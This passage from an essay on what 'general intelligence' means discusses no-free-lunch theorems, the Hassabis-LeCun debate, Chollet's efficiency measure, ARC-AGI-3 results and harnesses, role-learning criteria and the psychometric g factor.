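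### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

According to MIRI, Chollet wrote in 2017 that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that a theorem proves it. The theorem comes from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), which proved that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. A related theorem covers learning from examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), state that for yes-or-no questions, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

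For example, suppose a bank's application form has ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to fill it in. A lending policy approves or rejects each completed form, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. A new clerk doesn't know the policy but has seen the bank's decision on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible forms. This still leaves 2²⁴ policies, or about 17 million, that fit everything she has seen. For any form she hasn't seen, exactly half of those policies approve it and half reject it. If all policies are equally likely, the 1,000 decisions she has seen don't help her predict the other 24.

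Real banks use rules that fit in a sentence, such as "refuse anyone who has missed a payment", rather than policies picked at random from all 2¹⁰²⁴. Fewer than one in eight million of the possible policies can be written as a program of 1,000 bits or less. The rest need programs about as long as a complete list of the 1,024 decisions, so they have almost no pattern to learn.

The no free lunch theorem depends on averaging over all possible problems with equal weight, but nobody faces problems chosen that way. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data sets from very different fields are highly compressible, meaning they contain patterns. They also trained neural networks designed for recognising images on tables of data about things like airline delays, rearranged to look like pictures. The networks still learned, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. *What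 are the no free lunch theorems* argues, in reply to sceptics about AGI, that a general system only has to do well in our universe.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to support a more practical argument. If an agent divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. They conclude that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. They may be right, but their argument treats each task as needing its own separate share of energy. Reading, for example, is useful in almost every office job, and a worker has to learn it only once. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves mention that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure. An agent can also be general without matching specialists, as the handyman shows.

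Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake when he suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing the right one for each problem. A procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. Choosing among algorithms works in practice because real problems have patterns.

Once we leave out the patternless problems, some methods are clearly more general than others. MIRI illustrates this with four ways of predicting a series of heads and tails:

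| Predictor | Where it does well |
|---|---|
| Always gives heads a 73% chance | Coins that land heads 73% of the time |
| Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from past tosses | Coins with any fixed bias |
| A person | Biased coins, and also patterns such as heads, tails, tails, repeated |
| Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and favours short ones | Any series that a short enough program can generate |

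Humans are much more general than simple prediction rules but well short of universal. Laplace's rule gives the next toss a *(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)* chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails, or about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the series instead repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule will settle on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person soon predicts each toss with near certainty. Solomonoff induction would be more general than a person, but no ordinary computer can carry it out.

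### Hassabis and LeCun on finite minds

LeCun's view led to a public dispute in December 2025. He said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because it is meant to describe human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

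Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He was appealing to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He considers brains and the large models behind current AI to be approximate Turing machines.

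They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun and his co-authors answered Hassabis in their paper. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

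This answer works for the bank's form only if the form is short. With ten yes-or-no questions, any one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies fits on a few sheets of paper, and a patient clerk could apply whichever one the bank gave her. With 100 questions, a full list of decisions would have more than 10³⁰ entries, which no clerk or computer could store. This limit applies to every finite agent, so it can't show that humans are specialised in a way that a better-designed agent would avoid.

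Kasparov is more general than Deep Blue, but if being finite is enough to make an agent specialised, both are simply specialists. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives AlphaGo as an intermediate case. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, and the methods behind it also worked for chess and Atari games, so they were more general than Deep Blue, although they couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

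Words for matters of degree don't need a perfect example. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* uses strength to illustrate this. Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights and many similar tasks, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to be infinitely strong. Similarly, a person can be more general than Deep Blue without being able to learn everything.

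Hassabis is therefore right that general and universal intelligence are different. But his appeal to Turing machines reintroduces universality, because learning anything computable is a universal ability. No program can do this, even with unlimited time. For any program that predicts the next item in a series of yeses and noes, we can build a series by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The series is computable, because a computer can produce it this way, but the program gets every item wrong. Another program with the series built in could predict it perfectly, so no program could be general by Yampolskiy's definition either.

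Hassabis could make a weaker claim, limited to series that some program can generate within a fixed number of steps per item. With unlimited time, a very simple machine can learn any of these. It goes through all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and predicts with the first one that fits the items seen so far. When that program makes a mistake, the machine moves on to the next one that fits. Eventually it reaches a program that predicts every later item correctly.

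This machine would be useless because it would have to check too many programs. A 100-bit program contains about as much information as thirteen typed characters, but there are about 2¹⁰¹ programs of that length or less. Checking a billion of them a second would take about 80 trillion years. If we allow unlimited time, the machine counts as general, but so does an ordinary computer running a chess program, since its hardware could run something else. People are different because of how much they can learn in a few years with an ordinary brain. On this point, LeCun is right that generality depends on what a system can do with finite resources.

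### General with respect to which tasks

An intermediate view is that generality is always relative to a stated distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks and how often each comes up. Majumdar (2026) formalizes this view in *The Relativity of AGI*. A claim that an agent is general has to specify the family of tasks, their distribution, how performance is scored, and a budget of resources such as time, memory, practice and tools. In Majumdar's framework, a claim that leaves these out is undefined rather than false.

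The agent's average performance is a weighted sum, like the share of roles filled in a role test, but it weights each task by how often the task comes up and counts partial scores. Majumdar's other requirements for a general agent include that experience with some tasks helps it with new ones, and that it can combine tasks it has mastered separately.

One of his theorems explains why the demand to fill arbitrary roles is so severe. If a critic may choose any distribution over tasks, the critic can put all the weight on the agent's worst task, so the agent can guarantee only its score on that task. Even if a surgeon did a thousand things well, this test would judge her entirely on whatever she does worst, perhaps flying an airliner.

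Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile, because a small change in the distribution of tasks can destroy it. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds on at least 90% of tasks, and it currently succeeds on 95%. If tasks that it always fails replace 6% of the mixture, its success rate drops to 89.3% and it no longer counts as general. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 10% here. In any case, such a change hardly makes the system's abilities more fragile than anyone else's. The example is mainly a reason to report the success rate, not just whether it passes a threshold.

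A more serious problem is that somebody could choose the distribution to suit the agent. Majumdar proves that generality is relative by comparing a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. By the same method, Deep Blue could achieve perfect average performance on a distribution containing only chess, and it would be absurd to call that generality. A high score is evidence of breadth only if the distribution includes many different kinds of task, and the tester should choose the distribution before knowing which agents will take the test.

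With that condition, comparisons can be fairly stable even when people disagree about the weights. Suppose a test consists of chess and nineteen everyday tasks. A person scores 0.1 on chess and 0.6 on each of the others, while Deep Blue scores 1 on chess and 0 on everything else. If chess has a weight of *w*, the person's average is 0.6 − 0.5*w* and Deep Blue's is *w*. Deep Blue scores higher only if chess gets more than 40% of the weight, so someone who gives chess 1% and someone who gives it 30% will agree that the person does better overall.

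The comparison between a person and a current AI model depends more on the mixture of tasks, because each is far better than the other at many things. A mixture with a lot of mathematics and programming favours the model, and one with a lot of cooking and childcare favours the person. Each result is correct, but only for that mixture.

Specifying the tasks in each claim also helps resolve the puzzle about roles. An ordinary adult can be general across the varied problems of everyday life but not across all the jobs in the economy. LeCun can add, without contradiction, that she is extremely specialised relative to all computable problems. None of these claims specifies how much time she has to prepare. A carpenter with only a week would probably fail as a construction architect, but the Danish carpenters had three or four years.

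## Learning a role instead of already filling it

Under the learning criterion, an agent is general if it can learn a wide range of roles, even if it can't fill any of them yet. Evaluators therefore give the agent time to train before they judge it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. LeCun holds a similar view, but his reason is that people are specialised. Sutskever thought the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" had misled everyone into picturing a finished mind that can already do everything. People adopted "AGI" in reaction to narrow programs that could only play chess or checkers. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body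 of text before anyone gives it a particular job, then made models better at more or less everything at once.

Sutskever instead imagined a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows very little and sets out to become a programmer or a doctor. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job in the economy rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes. They were discussing superintelligence. Requiring the ability to learn every job is too strict for ordinary general intelligence, since some people would probably make poor surgeons after any amount of training.

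### Which roles an agent can reach

To make the criterion precise, first fix a standard for each role, such as the performance of a typical qualified worker. Let *T(a, r, h, k)* be the shortest time in which agent *a* can reach the standard in role *r*, if it starts with knowledge *k* and gets at most *h* hours of instruction. The roles it can learn within time *t* are then

*L(a; t, h, k) = { r : T(a, r, h, k) ≤ t }*

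and the agent is more general the more roles this set contains, provided that the roles are of different kinds. All three limits matter. With unlimited time, even a very crude learner gets there in the end. With unlimited instruction, a tutor could stand behind the learner and dictate every move. And unless the tester states the starting knowledge, a qualified pilot will seem to have learned to fly in no time at all.

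Suppose a tester compares an office program that can't learn anything new, a clerk aged 45 and an 18-year-old who has just left school, and offers each of them the same instruction. The times in this table are invented:

| Role | Office program | Clerk | School-leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Ready now | Ready now | 2 weeks |
| Bookkeeper | Ready now | Ready now | 9 months |
| Paralegal | Ready now | 1 year | 1 year |
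| Electrician | Never | 4 years | 4 years |
| Airline pilot | Never | 6 years | 3 years |
| **Roles within one week** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Roles within five years** | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The ranking reverses completely. An employer who needs someone by Monday should use the one-week count, which ranks the program first and the school-leaver last. But few people would call the program the most generally intelligent of the three, and the five-year count fits that judgement better. If the tester allowed six years, the clerk would tie with the school-leaver.

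The table treats each role separately. The school-leaver could learn any one of the five jobs within five years, but learning all five would take her nearly nine. If she had five years in total, she could manage four, the same as the clerk. I think the separate count is a better measure of generality, because the combined count mostly shows how many careers fit into a given number of years.

Counting the roles an agent can already fill also mixes what it has learned with how well it learns. The clerk can keep the books only because she learned bookkeeping years ago. A tester could avoid this problem by comparing agents that start with the same knowledge. This is feasible for two school-leavers, but not for a person and a model trained on a large part of the internet.

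### Chollet's measure

François Chollet tried to correct for knowledge instead of equalising it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. For tasks with a fixed pass mark, the formula is

*I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]*

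| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ω* | How much value we place on being good at the task |
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as good enough |
| *C* | A curriculum, meaning the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training |
| *p(C)* | The probability of that curriculum; the sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to *θ* |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond the training |
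| *P* | Priors, or how much of the solution the learner had at the start |
| *E* | Experience, or how much relevant new information the learner took in |

Chollet measures the last three relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the learner's initial state supplies 100 of those bits, *P* is 0.1.

*E* adds up only the useful information that was new to the learner at each step. If a fast learner absorbs everything in the first ten of a hundred lessons, the other ninety add nothing to *E*, but all hundred count for a slow learner who needs them.

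Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had the learner's initial state and the simplest program that handles every training situation perfectly. It is zero if that program also handles the test. Chollet gives the example of a 10-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get the most candy so far, and who is therefore badly prepared for the rest of life despite performing perfectly in training.

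Suppose two learners reach the pass mark on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so dividing the difficulty by their sum gives 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.6, which gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The first is therefore twice as intelligent on this task. If the first reached the pass mark under only half of the possible curricula, weighted by probability, its score would halve and the two would tie. A system with the whole solution built in has nothing left to generalise, so it scores zero however well it performs. The office program would therefore get no credit for its three jobs.

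This result follows from Chollet's distinction between a learner and the "skill program" it produces, which is a fixed set of abilities for one task. A surgeon's technique is a product of her intelligence, and on his account a machine could have the technique without the intelligence. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning manifests intelligence. I agree, though a measure of how well agents learn can be useful without covering everything people mean by the word.

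However, a system that learns efficiently may be able to learn only a narrow range of tasks. Chollet defines a system's scope as the set of valued tasks it can learn to do well enough, which is the learning criterion without a time limit. His formula averages over a scope that the tester chooses, and doesn't reward a system for having a larger one. A learner that could master any card game after three hands, but nothing else, might average higher on card games than a person does over thousands of tasks. Chollet's definition therefore doesn't support the inference in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) that a more intelligent system is also a more general one. Chollet recommends comparing systems only on tasks that all of them can learn, with the same pass mark and similar prior knowledge.

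Nobody can calculate the score exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on finding shortest programs. Chollet offered the formula as a guide to designing tests and did not claim it was the one true definition.

### Speed of learning

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the speed with which an agent acquires new skills. They use it to measure superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his calling such a system general and to his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They point out that programs that improve by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them.

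The proposal includes no formula or test results and leaves "useful" undefined, so it is a direction for research more than a working measure. Unlike Chollet's measure, speed alone also doesn't correct for what the learner already knew. An Italian speaker may learn Spanish in four months while a Korean speaker needs twelve, but this doesn't make the Italian speaker a better learner, because much of Spanish was already familiar to him.

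It also matters whether learning speed is measured in time or in amount of practice. A program that plays Go against itself can play more games in a day than a person can in a lifetime, so it can learn in less time than a person while needing many more games. An employer may care only about the time. The number of games seems more relevant to comparing intelligence, because a faster computer would reduce the time without making the program any better at learning from a game.

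Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on learning have a clear metric, whereas definitions based on doing need an ever-growing list of benchmarks. This advantage is smaller than they suggest, because a tester measuring how fast an agent learns new skills still has to choose a list of skills and decide when the agent has learned each one. The tester can keep that list short by sampling, but could shorten a role test the same way.

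### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and is the best-known attempt to test fast learning in practice. It consists of 135 small video games that players have never seen. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

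The designers tried to keep acquired knowledge out of the games. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents. They also wanted each game to be new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the foundation deliberately made the private ones different and harder.

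The score depends on how many moves the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the agent takes *a*, it scores *(h/a)²*. An agent that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An agent that completes a level in fewer moves than the baseline earns a little extra, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an agent that matched the baseline on the first four levels and couldn't finish the fifth would get 67%.

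Moves roughly correspond to what Chollet calls experience, because each one gives the player new information. The score does not count thinking between moves. It also has no term for prior knowledge. Instead, the foundation excludes systems prepared for the benchmark and relies on the design of the games to make other knowledge useless.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this figure combines the results of different people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. For many games, six or more did. A typical participant would still have failed some of the games.

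The baseline for each level is also higher than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. The foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. If four out of ten people complete a level, the third-best sets the baseline, and an agent that exactly matched this "human" level would have beaten the fourth finisher and the six who failed, or seven people out of ten. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original baseline was even stricter because it used the second-best of the ten players.

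### Astra's two scores

At launch the best models scored 0.5% or less. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

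A model in the standard harness is like a chess player who forgets her thoughts after every move and has only her notes to go on. Human players didn't have this handicap, so 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness too.

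The same issue had come up in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the company let it retain its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness containing knowledge about the benchmark is not.

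With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human participants cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet's paper lists computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a measure could include, and Astra's result might look quite different on those.

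Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's leaderboard for November 2026 gives GPT-6.2 a score of 100%, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores for the standard harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has this ability. It said at launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and it gives good reasons: the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, and they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Faisal says a successor, ARC-AGI-4, should follow in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

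ARC Prize's definition of AGI also becomes a composite human standard if it covers every skill that at least one person can learn and requires a system to match the people who learn each one well.

### From puzzles to jobs

A full score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can learn small, unfamiliar games from very little experience. This is part of what the learning criterion requires, and it is impressive that models went from almost nothing to 99.9% in about six months. But the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, while learning a role takes months, and few jobs give feedback after every move. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result great but expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

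Whether performance on the games predicts performance in jobs is an empirical question. In 2019, Chollet wrote that one weakness of the original ARC was that nobody had shown what else success on the test predicted. He admitted that his hopes for it might turn out as badly as Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to progress in broad mental abilities.

Results since then don't suggest a close link between scores on the games and scores on paid work. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games but about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, the test made of freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 has a slightly lower top score on the games and about twice the score on the projects. This compares only two models, and the freelance test measures what a system can do straight away, so it isn't a fair test of learning. But it does show that a model can score almost perfectly on the games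 and still fail most of a set of paid projects.

A more direct test would resemble a probationary period. The tester would pick several jobs that neither the AI nor the human recruits can do, and give the AI and the recruits the same manuals, access to a supervisor and chances to practise. The tester would check their work after a week, a month and a year. Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company probably take about six months to become productive on balance, so the test would be slow for research jobs. It would be quicker for jobs at a hotel reception desk or in a warehouse. The results would fill in a table like the one for the clerk and the school-leaver, but with measured times.

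### Who did the learning

Suppose that in March a company's model can't do tax accounting. Its engineers collect thousands of tax returns, hire accountants to grade the model's attempts, and train it again. By September it can. This could count as the system learning a new role or as the company building a new system.

In Chollet's terms, the answer depends on which part counts as the learner. In his example of an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, the algorithm is the intelligent system, and the trained network is only the skill program it produces. On that view, the September model learned nothing, because the learning was done by the training process, with a great deal of help from the people who ran it.

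Learning still counts when people help, because medical students also rely on others to choose their textbooks, set their exams and correct their stitches. The definition includes *h*, the hours of instruction, to measure how much help the learner needed. If 200 engineers and accountants work for six months to add one role, the tester should record 100 person-years of instruction. A human accountant needs far less, even if we include a share of the time spent writing the textbooks.

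ARC Prize ran into this problem with a harness that a team at Duke University built after seeing a few of the public games. According to the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with the harness. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had done much of the learning and put the results into the software. This is why Chollet's rule about settings is sensible. Help that would be equally useful for any task can count as part of the system, but help from someone who knew the task in advance should count as instruction.

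The line is harder to draw for the model itself. The foundation found that Gemini 3, while solving puzzles from an earlier version of ARC, matched the numbers in the grid to the right colours without being told the code. Its training data had evidently included many puzzles of this kind, by accident or on purpose. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles needs little experience with the next one, so it will appear to learn quickly on a test that counts experience only from the first move. Private games that differ from the public ones reduce this risk, but outside testers still can't see what the developer used for training.

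Astra avoided part of the difficulty by working out the games' rules while playing. It tracked objects, coordinates and plans in a compact notation it made up as it went along, and OpenAI's engineers didn't have to retrain it for each game. But a human employee also carries what she learns into the following year. A system whose notes and reasoning disappear at the end of a session may be able to learn a ten-minute game but not a job. Sutskever's emphasis on continual learning is about this ability to retain what has been learned.

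### The limits of aptitude

Even with more time and better teaching, a person could not learn every role. Magnus Carlsen has had the time, the teaching and the talent to master chess, and he still can't play as well as a good program. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a trivial rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost the same when written down, but only the first resembles navigation, which our brains evolved to do.

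A defender of the learning criterion can accept that these limits make an agent's range smaller, because the criterion requires only a wide range. But the defender can't require the ability to learn arbitrary roles, because that would bring back a milder form of the original puzzle. The labour studies don't show how many roles an ordinary adult could learn in five years, so we can use the criterion to compare agents but can't say exactly where the human level is.

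A language model may fail to become an electrician only because it has no hands. That doesn't count against its intelligence, just as unsteady hands don't count against an aspiring surgeon's. If a tester gives the model a robot body and it still can't learn to wire a house, the failure is relevant to judging its intelligence.

### Learning once and copying

People have to learn a role one by one, but once an AI has learned it, its owner can copy the AI to fill every vacancy. This makes an AI's learning far more valuable without making the AI a better learner. Suppose a country needs 500 radiographers and each person takes two years to train, for a total of 1,000 years of training. An AI might learn ten times as slowly and need 20 years' worth of practice, but it would need that practice only once, so the total would be 2% of what people need. A health minister might reasonably choose the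 AI, even though it would still be a much worse learner than a person on Chollet's measure if it started with similar knowledge.

Copies can also learn different things. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel described a model whose copies work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and then combine what they have learned into one model that can do every job. People can't merge their minds this way, and Patel thought such a model would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever replied that wide deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, though he found it hard to say how rapid. He didn't explain how the merging would work.

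Merging may be difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. The merged model might then be worse at radiography than the copy that learned only radiography.

If merging does work, a thousand copies could learn a thousand occupations in six months by each learning one, even if no copy learned faster than a person. One person would need 500 years to learn them all. The merged system would be a thousand times faster in calendar time, but it would have used the same 500 years of experience. A tester should therefore report both the calendar time and the total experience of all the copies.

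## The common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. The oldest measure associated with general intelligence relies on this pattern, so testing takes only an afternoon, whereas finding out what an agent can learn may take months or years.

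### From scores to a factor

Suppose five people take three tests, each marked out of ten:

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Cara | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Dev | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Eve | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

The average on each test is 5. The correlation between two tests measures how closely people's distances from the average go together:

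*r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)*

Here *x* and *y* are a person's scores on the two tests, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average scores on those tests. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the top of the fraction is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the bottom is 10, so the correlation is 0.5. The other two pairs of tests also have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores on two tests rose and fell exactly in step, their correlation would be 1.

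The next step is to replace the three scores with one. The first principal component is the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the weights are equal, so the component ranks people by their totals. For *t* tests with a correlation of *r*, its share of the variance is

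*(1 + (t − 1)r) / t*

This gives two thirds for the three tests above. For ten tests all correlated at 0.3, it gives (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37%. The other nine components account for 7% each, so the first stands out even though the correlations are so modest that someone above the median on one of these tests has only about a 60% chance of being above it on another.

The 37% slightly overstates how much the tests have in common, because each test contributes to the total that is supposed to explain it. Even if the ten tests were unrelated, the figure would be 10%. Factor analysis avoids this by separating what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. Here it would find a common factor accounting for 30% of the variance. The g factor is this common part, although many researchers estimate it with the first principal component.

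Scores on real mental tests correlate more strongly than scores on the ten tests in this example. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variance. The factor doesn't depend much on which tests are used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. Later theories added several broad abilities between g and the individual tests, but most kept something like g at the top.

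None of this proves that people have a single general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the theory that one mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson proposed a different cause in 1916. Suppose the mind has a thousand small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 300 of them. Any two tests will share about 90 skills, which is 30% of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.3. Ten such tests would produce the same 37%, even though people in this example have no general ability and differ only in how many useful skills they have.

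### What g predicts at work

Whatever causes g, it helps employers predict performance in many different jobs. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential estimate of 0.51 for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to about 0.31.

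An employer who chooses the applicant with the higher test score from a pair would pick the better worker about 67% of the time if the correlation is 0.51 and about 60% of the time if it is 0.31, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures assume that test scores and job performance follow a bivariate normal distribution.

The disagreement is about statistical corrections. The correlation in the raw data behind the older estimate was only 0.28. Raw correlations are too low partly because supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance, and partly because of range restriction. A law firm that hires only high scorers ends up with lawyers whose scores are all similar, so the scores can't predict much about which of them will do best. Among all the applicants, the test might have predicted performance quite well. If applicants' scores are *u* times as spread out as those of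 the people hired, the usual correction turns an observed correlation *r* into

*ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)*

With *u* at 1.5, the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.43. If the workers' scores were in fact as spread out as the applicants', the added 0.13 is an error.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes flaws in how earlier reviews applied this correction. Many of the underlying studies tested current employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test. Their scores may be nearly as spread out as applicants', but reviewers corrected them as though the test had screened out the low scorers.

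Ones and Viswesvaran, in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the correction is appropriate for studies of current employees too, and that the true correlation is not much lower than researchers had thought. They have a point, since an employer can narrow the range of ability without using a test, for example by requiring a degree. Other critics object that the lower estimate doesn't account for job complexity. But a later paper, *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, accepts that the old figure was considerably too high. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now be the best predictor. Range restriction among current employees probably varies from employer to employer, so I doubt that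 a single correction suits them all.

Either figure helps explain how people can be general without being interchangeable. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variance in performance, and one of 0.51 for 26%. The rest depends on things such as job knowledge, effort, personality and luck. The studies also compare workers within a job. A study of pilots, for example, finds that those with higher scores tend to fly somewhat better, but all of them have had flight training, so it doesn't show that a high scorer could fly without it.

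A strong g factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities. In the earlier example of ten abilities with correlations of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance, yet only 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

### The same analysis of AI models

Researchers can do the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three moderately related factors rather than a single general one, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance. With so few models, the statistical fit was fairly poor.

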